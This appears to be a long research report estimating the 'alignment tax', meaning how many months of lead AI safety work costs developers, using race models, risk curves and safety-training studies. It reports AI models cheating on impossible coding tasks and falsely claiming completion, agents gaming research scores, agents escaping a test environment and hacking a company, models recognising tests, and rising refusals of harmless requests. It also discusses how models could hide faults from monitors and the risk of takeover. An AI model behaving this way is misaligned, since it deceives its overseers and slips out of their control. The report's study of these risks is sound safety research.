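Running costs matter more when the model is doing the developer's own research. Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that in-house alignment research can bear a heavy performance tax, but his argument doesn't extend to AI that works on capabilities. If an aligned model has to answer every research question twice to match an unaligned one, it uses twice the compute for the same work. At worst this is equivalent to halving the research share, which uses up 4.1 months of lead in Gan's model. The real loss would be smaller, since some research compute goes to training runs and experiments that the tax doesn't affect.

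Spending more to run a model can also recover lost capability. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which use more compute on each answer. On the ECI, the Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored between 1.8 and 3.0 points higher than the ordinary versions released on the same days. At 14 points a year, that is 1.5 to 2.6 months of progress. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the Pro version scored higher in all three pairs. A developer whose model lost two points to safety training might therefore make up the loss by spending more on each answer rather than accepting a delay.

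Staff time is another cost that may not cause delay. If a safety team needs two months to test a model, but other release preparations take six weeks anyway, the tests delay the release by only about two weeks. Even that delay may not reduce the developer's lead in capability. If its researchers can use the finished model internally and start work on the next one, the developer loses sales but no research time. The lead shrinks only if the tests also hold up research, for example because the developer won't let its own staff use the model until it passes.

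### Refusals and test scores

A fall in a test score has to become a fall in overall capability before anyone can convert it into months. Turning round the formula behind the ECI, in which *a* is the slope for the test, a fall in score from *p* to *q* corresponds to a capability loss of

[ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))] / *a*

A drop from 90% to 85% is then more than twice as large a loss as a drop from 50% to 45%, although both are five points. Converting either drop into months requires the slope for that test. And a loss on one test may not appear on others, in which case the overall index would fall much less.

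Refusals are even harder to convert into months of lead. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. On 9% of the questions, the model refused or the system fell back on another model, but its score of 53% was still the highest by more than seven points. Counting those questions as failures could lower the score by up to nine points, enough to eliminate its lead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the same pattern across independent tests. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it had refused, but ranked significantly lower when testers scored refusals as failures.

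The right method depends on what the developer wants to know. Customers lose something when a model refuses their request, so scoring refusals as failures is a reasonable way to measure how much the safeguards hurt them. But a rival gains no time when Fable 5 declines a chemistry question, because Anthropic could switch off the safeguards for its own researchers and still have the capability. The share of harmless requests that a model refuses is therefore almost useless for estimating how many months of lead its developer has used up, as are win rates.

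### Costs in months

The table lists the conversions. The takeoff figures come from Gan's model, with an 18-month takeoff and compute that doubles every six months, and they measure the delay to the end of the takeoff. All of them assume the rival's pace doesn't change.

| Cost | Main assumption | Months of lead |
|---|---|---|
| One ECI point | Frontier gains 14–15 points a year | 0.8–0.9 |
| Two ECI points | Same | 1.6–1.7 |
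| Time horizon 20% shorter | Horizon doubles every four months | 1.3 |
| Time horizon halved | Same | 4 |
| 25% more training compute | Effective compute grows 15-fold a year (30-fold in brackets) | 1.0 (0.8) |
| 100% more training compute | Same | 3.1 (2.4) |
| Ten times the training compute | Same | 10.2 (8.1) |
| Research share cut from 50% to 45% | Takeoff | 0.6 |
| Research share cut from 50% to 30% | Takeoff | 3.0 |
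| Research share cut from 50% to 25% | Takeoff | 4.1 |
| Safety share raised from 5% to 14.8% | Takeoff, compute taken from customers | 0 |
| Same | Takeoff, compute taken from research | 1.2 |
| Filters that add 23.7% to running costs | Takeoff, compute taken from research | 1.4 |
| One-month pause at the start | Takeoff, compute keeps growing | 0.4 |
| One-month pause at the end | Same | 0.95 |
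| One-month pause at any time | Compute stops growing too | 1 |
| Release held back for a month | Research continues with the finished model | 0 |

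## How large might the tax be for AI that can replace AI researchers?

Nobody has measured the alignment tax on AI that can replace AI researchers, because no developer has built such a system. The available figures are judgements or come from models built on judgements, and they range from almost no delay to more than 25 years.

The estimates differ partly because people have different projects in mind. Leike, who now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, asks what it would take to build an automated researcher that people can trust with alignment work. Kokotajlo asks what it would take to get all the way to superintelligence safely. The first could take weeks and the second many years, so both of them could be right.

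### Little or no delay

The best evidence for a small tax comes from Anthropic's recent models. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes the company's main alignment test. One AI model tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving, for instance by telling it that it will be shut down unless it harms someone, and another model judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Earlier that year, several companies' models had lied or cheated on coding tests, and Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, which he now says "didn't age well".

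The repairs also took little work, most of it done by one researcher. To stop models from misbehaving when they act on their own, Anthropic wrote some training examples, some practice tasks and some synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. The measured rate of this misbehaviour was close to zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Leike thinks people can leave aligning a superintelligence to a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Human researchers could still check its work, because it would be in their own field. He expects this model to emerge through many small improvements, so developers could update their safety measures with each one. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to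 keep their AI tools. If Leike is right, much of the safety work can go on alongside ordinary development and the extra delay could be a few weeks, though he gives no figure.

Leike himself warns that developers are still working in "easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, improving a model's alignment will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team also spent much of 2025 on hard tasks whose results are a matter of judgement, such as alignment research, but made little progress. He thinks developers can work around the problem, for example by having AI try many ideas and filtering the results.

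A more difficult objection, from a reader's comment under the post, is that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. A research project also involves small judgements throughout, such as what to plot or which result to flag, so nobody can pick them out and check them separately. A developer that took this seriously would need slow, independent checks on its AI's research, which would bring back much of the delay.

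Other researchers have gone further than Leike. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. His new figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so it is in effect an estimate of the risk if nobody accepts a larger alignment tax than they do now.

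### From months to a decade

The first three of Greenblatt's five plans of October 2025 differ in how much extra time there is to work on alignment. International cooperation provides ten years under Plan A, the US government provides one to three years under Plan B, and a willing leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months under Plan C. Plans D and E cover less willing companies. Under Plan D, a small team works with limited compute and almost no extra time, and under Plan E, almost nobody works on alignment.

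He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, 75% under Plan E, and in between for the other plans. The periods are estimates of how much time somebody could secure, not how much the work needs. Plan A also assumes heavy spending on safety and a slow, controlled takeoff, so the extra ten years can't account for all of the fall from 75% to 7%.

The *AI 2040* roadmap widens the range of leads in Plan C to between one and 12 months. It assumes that the leader's management will make major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but will still lean towards pressing on. Even so, it rates a takeover as arguably the most likely outcome, because the company would have too little time to become confident in its systems. The company would also sometimes have to go ahead at substantial risk because it thought its rivals posed a greater danger. The roadmap predicts that real companies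 will behave much less sensibly than this. The two leading companies were at most weeks apart in mid-2026, so either of them acting alone would have had a lead at or below the bottom of Plan C's range.

Kokotajlo thinks a few months is probably too little. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said he expects developers will need to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Together these halts would probably add more than a year. If only people did the research, he would expect even a decade to be too short. With a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed, a few years might be enough. His estimate therefore depends heavily on whether developers can make the first automated researchers honest.

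Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, explains the scenario's plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The US and China let AI reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s and then stop. This gives them time to use these systems for alignment work, keeping them in heavily guarded data centres where AI from other companies and countries watches everything they do. These precautions matter because people would be using the systems before they had good reason to trust them. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under this plan at roughly 15%, about twice what Greenblatt gives for his own Plan A.

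Governments can't extend the delay forever either. Alexander points out that arms-control agreements tend to collapse, some after decades and the Iran nuclear deal after barely two years. He also cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that a country hiding 1.5% of its computing power could build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let much smaller groups build one too. If alignment takes 50 years, even a treaty between the US and China probably won't hold long enough.

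### How risk falls with delay

Greenblatt's figures give the two ends of a curve on which risk falls as delay increases. Gan's takeoff model gives points in between, starting from an example in *How to Pace the US Frontier*, a policy proposal the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. In the example, an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government caps it, cuts that chance to about 40%.

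To fit the regime into the model, Gan treats it as a 12-month pause in capability research at the start of the takeoff. Safety research continues during the pause, and each month of it multiplies the danger still ahead by about 0.92. After a pause of *L* months, the total hazard over the takeoff is

*H* = 1.39 × e^(−0.086*L*) + 0.027 × (1 − e^(−0.086*L*))

and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The first term is the danger of the takeoff itself. The second is the danger from the system the developer already has, which remains in use during the pause. With no pause, *H* is 1.39 and the risk is 75%. With a 12-month pause, *H* is about 0.51 and the risk is 40%.

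The table shows the formula's results for other pauses. The last column uses Gan's lower case, in which the risk starts at 25% and a 12-month pause cuts it to 10%.

| Pause at the start of takeoff | Risk, starting from 75% | Risk, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% |
| 2 months | 69% | 22% |
| 6 months | 57% | 16% |
| 9 months | 48% | 13% |
| 12 months | 40% | 10% |
| 24 months | 18% | 4% |
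| 36 months | 8% | 2% |

The alignment tax depends on how much risk the developer will accept, so no single row of this table gives its size. If the risk starts at 75%, a developer that would accept 50% needs a pause of about eight months, one that would accept only 10% needs 33 months, and one that would accept only 5% needs 47. In the lower case, a 12-month pause is enough for 10%, and 21 months for 5%. The same company's lead could therefore be long enough under one risk limit and far too short under another, even if the company learned nothing new about its system.

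The first months of the pause also reduce the risk most. Starting from 75%, the risk falls by 35 percentage points in the first year, 22 in the second and about ten in the third. The two to nine months of Greenblatt's Plan C would leave the risk between 69% and 48%, which is consistent with the roadmap's warning that Plan C may well fail.

The risk also depends on how a developer uses the delay. If every company slows its research so that the takeoff lasts 12 months longer, the risk falls to 47% instead of 40%. A slower company reaches the early stages only a little later than it would have, so it has learned less about safety by then. Stretching the takeoff by 37 months lowers the risk to 12%, and stretching it by 51 months lowers it to 6%.

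The curve is drawn through two judgements, and its shape depends on the assumption that every month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge. The results are sensitive to that amount. If safety research were only three quarters as productive, the risk would be 86% without a pause and 60% with a 12-month pause. If it were twice as productive, the risks would be 32% and 6%. The starting point is just as uncertain. The lower case uses a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of only 5–10%.

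### The case that no lead is long enough

If the lessons of safety research done before the dangerous stage no longer apply during it, a pause doesn't help. In Gan's model, it even raises the risk slightly, because the developer spends longer with a system that is already somewhat dangerous. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, fear something close to this. They have long argued that people may have to get alignment right on the first attempt.

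They argue that once an AI system could overpower the people who built it, developers can no longer learn from their mistakes. Earlier systems are weaker and have fewer options, so a method that works on them may fail on a system that powerful. A capable system with aims of its own would also have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed to. So a developer could spend a year improving its test results and be no closer to safety. According to Transformer, Yudkowsky still fears that developers won't have enough time for trial and error before very capable AI arrives.

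Yudkowsky's 2017 figure of 50% more time or two more years is less mild than it seems by comparison. It was the minimum for a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system, so a developer could spend that extra time and still be more likely than not to fail. For a long project, the figure also comes to two years, which is several times longer than any lead in the evidence from 2026.

Some readers of *AI 2040* want much more time than the scenario offers. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argues that humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Another puts the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human control at 98% if the leading companies carry on much as they have. The discussion also includes a proposal to halt development for more than 25 years. These are informal remarks with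 no calculation behind the numbers, but they show that for some people the tax is time for different work from what companies already do, such as theoretical research that needs little computing power, or raising human intelligence so that more capable people can work on alignment.

Those alternatives are slow. One of the scenario's writers replied that raising intelligence across the whole population within 30 years would be almost impossible. The Plan C roadmap considers another route, copying human brains into software so that people could work at the speed of AI. It suggests, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years once powerful AI exists and could cost trillions of dollars. It rates the idea as almost hopeless if a single company has to finish the work before its competitors catch up.

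The pessimists' record gives some reason to doubt them. One reply to the post *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that they expected artificial intelligence to pursue a goal ruthlessly, whereas the systems companies have built behave much more like people. This should lower confidence in the rest of the pessimists' theory, but it doesn't refute the theory, because its most important predictions are about systems more capable than people, and no such systems exist to test them on.

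### Will today's methods work on stronger systems?

The optimists think so mainly because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone tries to align them. Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that this gives them a fairly innate understanding of human values. Earlier systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing millions of games against itself, had no such understanding. Anthropic can give Claude a written set of principles only because the model has already learned roughly what "helpful" and "harmless" mean.

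But an AI can understand people's values without sharing them, and few researchers claim that present methods will work at every level of capability. Greenblatt told Transformer that using weaker AI to help people oversee stronger AI has worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks trouble is especially likely as AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what it does. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes the intermediate view that models do become more aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the rising stakes.

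The methods may also work for automated researchers but fail for the AI built a generation or two later. The tax would then be small when a company first hands its research to AI and become large soon afterwards. Leike's plan allows for this, since the automated researchers are supposed to find the new methods. But he warns that capabilities may by then be improving so fast that the researchers have little time to find them.

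### Will mistakes show before they do lasting harm?

A mistake that developers can see delays them by the time it takes to repair, which is often short for present models. Garriga-Alonso expects this to continue. New models are very expensive and improve slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been smooth, so he doubts that any single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Developers could then fail many times and learn from each failure.

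Some failures have been visible, as when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't simply keep correcting such problems as they arose. He replied that a misaligned system might hide its faults, so developers couldn't quickly tell whether a fix had worked. They would have to show that the system was safe before relying on it, which he expects to take far longer than fixing a known fault.

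Anthropic has some evidence on hidden faults in current models. Its researchers found that some training data made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice when it was being tested. After they removed the data, the model noticed less often and behaved better, which suggests that its earlier good results weren't mainly due to it knowing it was being tested. Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models. The post *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* says that models disguising their reasoning could defeat its plans but probably won't. If that judgment is wrong, a developer that relied on reading its model's reasoning might not discover the error until it had used up its lead.

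### How safe is "aligned enough"?

People who agree about everything else can still disagree about how large the tax is because they accept different levels of risk. A developer that shared Dalrymple's view and was willing to accept an 8% chance of human extinction would have no reason to delay. But Transformer points out that even a 5% chance could make AI the largest threat humanity faces.

Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors. Every plan with a risk estimate in this debate fails that standard, including the ones that take ten years. A longer pause at the start of the takeoff wouldn't be enough either. In Gan's main case, the risk never falls below about 2.7%, however long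 the pause, because the developer's existing system remains slightly dangerous during it.

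## What could make the tax rise or fall?

Researchers have found several ways to make models safer with little loss of ability, and AI systems have begun to find more. Such work could reduce the alignment tax for faults that developers can measure, much as a redesign cut the extra compute needed to run Anthropic's misuse filters from about 24% to roughly 1%. The tax could still rise for much more capable systems, because the checks developers rely on may become slower or stop working.

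### Removing the damaging part of a safety update

Training changes a model through many small updates to its parameters. Each update moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change would increase the model's error fastest. An update that makes a model better at refusing harmful requests may also make it worse at following instructions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes a method called orthogonal gradient projection, which removes the part of each safety update that would impair instruction-following.

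The trainer picks a small set of ordinary examples for an ability worth protecting and calculates their gradient, *r*. A small change Δ to the parameters changes the error on those examples by about *r* · Δ, which is zero if the change is at right angles to *r*. The trainer therefore subtracts from the safety gradient, *g*, whatever part of it lies along *r*:

*g*′ = *g* − [(*g* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)] *r*

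In a model with two parameters, *g* might be (−3, 4) and *r* might be (1, 0). An ordinary update with a step size of 0.1 changes the parameters by (0.3, −0.4), which reduces the safety error by 2.5 but increases the error on the ordinary examples by 0.3. Projection changes *g* to (0, 4), so the update becomes (0, −0.4), which still reduces the safety error by 1.6 and leaves the ordinary error unchanged. To protect several abilities, the trainer removes the part of *g* that lies along each ability's gradient, and recalculates those gradients every few steps because they shift as the model changes.

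The main experiments protected truthfulness and helpfulness. The table averages the paper's scores on four safety tests and six general tests, for models trained on both example answers and comparisons between better and worse answers.

| Model | Stage | Safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 |
| | After ordinary safety training | 88.4 | 51.8 |
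| | After training with projection | 87.8 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Before safety training | 62.7 | 49.3 |
| | After ordinary safety training | 79.7 | 43.1 |
| | After training with projection | 80.0 | 47.9 |

Projection cut the loss of general ability from 5.1 points to 1.9 for Qwen and from 6.3 to 1.4 for Llama, with almost the same gain in safety. The paper's headline figure, a rise in "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen, is less informative because it averages percentage changes over all ten tests. About six sevenths of that rise comes from one very hard factual test, on which Qwen scored 3.3% before safety training, 0.5% after ordinary training and 3.0% with projection.

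The method moves some of the tax from performance to development. In one comparison, training took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and over four hours with ordinary data mixed in to protect the model's abilities. Projection also protects only the abilities the trainer thinks to sample. When the researchers protected only helpfulness, the model lost much more of its factual accuracy.

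### Small losses that depend on the set-up

*SAVeR²* uses a related projection, which alters the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the gradient for reasoning. The researchers tried it on models with up to 671 billion parameters, far larger than those in most studies of the tax. The largest, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 38 to 73 on a measure of how safely it reasoned and fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A 7-billion-parameter version improved from 44 to 93 on a set of safety tests and lost less than a point of general ability.

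The paper claims to have effectively eliminated the safety tax, but its results on refusals contradict this. The smaller model refused about 5% of harmless requests before the training, 22% afterwards, and 48% after a version of the training without the extra harmless requests. The training also included mathematics and coding problems, which may have hidden some of the loss on those subjects.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) changes much less of the model's behaviour. It adds a refusal direction to the internal activity of a copy of the model, so that the copy refuses everything. This is roughly the reverse of abliteration. It then finds the 50 tokens that this change most consistently makes more likely, and trains the original model to match the copy on those tokens only. The training needs just 100 harmful prompts.

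Average general ability changed by −0.8 to +0.3 points across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 4.6% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5 and from 2.9% to 0.9% for Qwen3. It fell less for two Llama models, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. All four models already refused most harmful requests, so these results don't show how much general ability an unsafe model would lose if it were made safe.

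A low tax in one experiment may not carry over to another, even with the same model and technique. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5 for safety with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 40% to 8%, and the model's mathematics score fell by one point, compared with 11 when they trained all the weights on the same kind of safety data. But when the projection researchers tried LoRA on the same model with different data, its instruction-following score fell from 64% to 51%, a larger drop than ordinary training caused.

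### Teaching good behaviour during pretraining

These methods all start with a finished model and mostly teach it to refuse. *Alignment Pretraining* instead aims to prevent deception, power-seeking and resistance to being shut down, which are closer to the dangers that matter for very capable systems. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

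The researchers then gave each model written scenarios with an aligned and a misaligned option. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model that had read the synthetic documents did so 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the rate on the first set of questions to 31%. After later training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model that had read the synthetic documents 9%.

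The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. The loss was only two points when the researchers added the documents in the last tenth of pretraining or in a short extra stage afterwards, and most of the benefit remained. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without repeating all of pretraining. The researchers didn't repeat the runs because pretraining is expensive, so chance may explain some of the differences.

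These are small losses for such a large change in behaviour, but choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent over several days. The models were too weak for a more realistic test. A model trained on thousands of stories about well-behaved AI may also have learned which answer people expect.

### AI systems that repair alignment failures

Automation could lower the development tax by doing the work of human researchers. Early in 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an AI agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested a more ambitious system on ten problems, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking.

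For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results with the others. The agents could see their scores on several safety tests, but the researchers kept one test hidden. A monitor stopped the agents from training on test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

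Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. They also improved results on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, while the paper says only that they largely preserved them. The capability check rejected a method only if its loss on one of three tests was statistically clear, so methods with small losses could pass.

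Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favored the agents because the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent used about $4 of computing an hour, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers received $150.

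In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet needed only about 2,400 training examples. But it chose its best attempt using the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The result covers only the ten known problems, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

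### What a 1,000% tax would cost

An AI that does alignment research can bear a heavy alignment tax of its own, as Leike argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, as long as the research is a small part of the developer's budget. If it would cost a share *a* of the next model's development budget and the tax is *t*, the total is

*a* × (1 + *t*)

With *a* at 1% and *t* at 1,000%, this gives the 11% in Leike's example. A tax of 10,000% would raise the total to 101% and double the cost of development. If the research cost 10% of the budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would bring the total to 110%.

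Alignment research stays at 11% of the budget if every generation has the same tax relative to an unaligned model. Its share grows if the tax compounds from one generation to the next. Suppose an aligned model needs twice the compute of an unaligned one and therefore does a poorer job of aligning its successor. The developer compensates by restricting the successor more heavily, so the successor needs four times the compute. If this continues, alignment research that would have cost 1% of the budget costs 2% in the first generation, 4% in the second and 32% in the fifth. If the initial tax were 1,000%, the research would cost 121% of the budget by the second generation. If it were 20%, the research would cost only 2.5% in the fifth.

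Compounding matters much less if researchers need to find only one method that works at every level of capability. Suppose the search would cost $1 billion without the tax and $11 billion with it (invented figures). If the world could raise $50 billion in time, researchers would still find the method, and the tax would only waste money. The tax would prevent the discovery if the world could raise only $5 billion.

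### Checks that could stop working

The tax would rise if developers could no longer catch misconduct by reading a model's reasoning, which takes little work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, often because the agent had written down what it was doing. One agent described resubmitting an unchanged model as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic warns that future models' misbehaviour may not appear in their reasoning. Developers would then need evidence that takes more work to gather, such as having a separate team repeat the work.

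Testing also takes more resources as models get better at recognising tests. For their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that made a model more likely to notice it was being tested, which left them fewer fixes to choose from. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) points out that an AI doing research might give a test away by naming its file "scheming_test.py". The AI could also leave subtler clues that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for.

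Developers' own 2026 safety reports show that models can be dishonest about work they can't do. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but people who give an AI an open research question usually don't know whether it has an answer.

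Bowkis and colleagues think automated alignment research could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it, because some of the most important tasks have no clear standard of success and people judge them badly. One such task is deciding what a test of a weaker model implies about a stronger one. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers removes only the mistakes they notice.

Combining results is difficult too. If five independent checks would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time, all five would miss it about 0.03% of the time. But if all five rest on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it up to 20% of the time. Such shared mistakes may be more common when the researchers are AIs with the same weights and training data.

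This argument has little direct experimental support, but the successes of automated researchers don't refute it, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems with measurable answers. People disagree about how much of the remaining work can be measured in the same way. For the part that can't, a developer must either pay for slow human checks or skip them, which would make the tax look small but risk leaving the developer confidently wrong.

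Even measurable faults may take longer to fix in more capable systems. Five agents can run 150 half-hour trials in 15 hours. If a fault appeared only after the model had worked independently for three days, the same agents would need 90 days to run that many trials. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Other faults may be too new or rare to have a test, which leaves automated researchers with no score to improve.

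### Signs that the tax is changing

A smaller loss on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence that the tax is falling, because developers may have stopped finding the harder faults. The measurements in the table would be more informative, especially if developers repeated them for each generation of models.

| Measurement | Tax falling | Tax rising |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lost in reaching a fixed failure rate | Shrinks as models improve | Grows |
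| Fixes developed on weaker models | Work on stronger ones and survive further training | Need replacing each time |
| Misconduct discovered by other means | Was visible in the model's reasoning | Left no trace there |
| Behaviour when a model suspects a test | Same as when it doesn't | Clearly better |
| Hidden faults that an outside team plants | Automated researchers find them without hints | They declare the model safe |
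| Time needed to test one fix | Hours | Weeks |

Some of these could move in opposite directions. If fixes became cheaper but automated researchers missed more of the planted faults, the tax would be falling for known problems and rising for unknown ones, which matter most when a developer decides whether to trust a very capable system.

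## Does being ahead make a racer more willing to pay for safety?

In theory, a developer that is far enough ahead will make sacrifices for safety. But a lead of a few months may change its behaviour very little, and can even make its rivals more reckless. The evidence consists of mathematical models of races and one online experiment. The models assume that each developer does what is best for itself, given what the others do. They disagree partly because the developer gives up something different for safety in each model.

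### How much safety a leader buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The subtraction represents the alignment tax, since complete safety lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability would.

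The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is Δ ahead of the team in second place. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. The rival's AI would then work with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, so that is what it can expect from overtaking. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

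*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt its rival to overtake. That level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap Δ is at least as large as *e*. When *e* is 1, a gap of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. The chance of disaster falls to 40% with a gap of 0.6, and to 0% with a gap of 1.

The same lead allows more safety when rivals are less hostile. With *e* at 0.5, a leader with a gap of 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.6, because its rival would rather see someone else build a safe AI than win with a dangerous one. The rival also takes precautions, at level 0.3. The difference between the two levels equals the gap, so the leader uses its whole lead for safety.

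These assumptions are about as favourable as possible to the idea that being ahead makes a racer more careful. The race ends when someone wins, so the leader has no reason to keep any of its lead in reserve. It also gains nothing from building a more capable AI than it needs to win, and it counts a disaster as the loss of everything it cares about.

### Hostility, secrecy and the number of teams

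Each team in the model has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Complete safety always uses up one unit of capability, so *μ* measures how much teams differ relative to the alignment tax. Doubling the tax has the same effect as halving *μ*.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case with *μ* = 2. It shows the chance of disaster for three levels of knowledge.

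| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous here mainly because they narrow the gap between the top two. The average gap with *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. A larger tax also increases the danger. If the tax for complete safety were twice as large, two fully hostile teams that knew each other's capabilities would face a 67% chance of disaster instead of 42%.

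Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions, while a team that knows no one's capability, including its own, plans for an average race. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks with safety if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win.

Secrecy can be more dangerous than openness. If *μ* is 0.5 and enmity is 0.25, two teams face a 73% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability, compared with 42% when they know each other's. The case for secrecy also assumes that teams choose their safety level once, whereas real developers can change course when they see what a rival is doing.

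### When a larger lead makes the race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner can cause a disaster, so a rival that cuts corners and loses does no harm. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, mainly considered races in which any developer can cause one. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the developers' performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are

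*A* × (safety compute)^*α* / performance^*θ*

Safety work uses compute that a developer could have put into performance. The exponent *θ* measures the alignment tax. When it is high, a more capable system needs much more safety work. *A* and *α* describe how productive safety work is.

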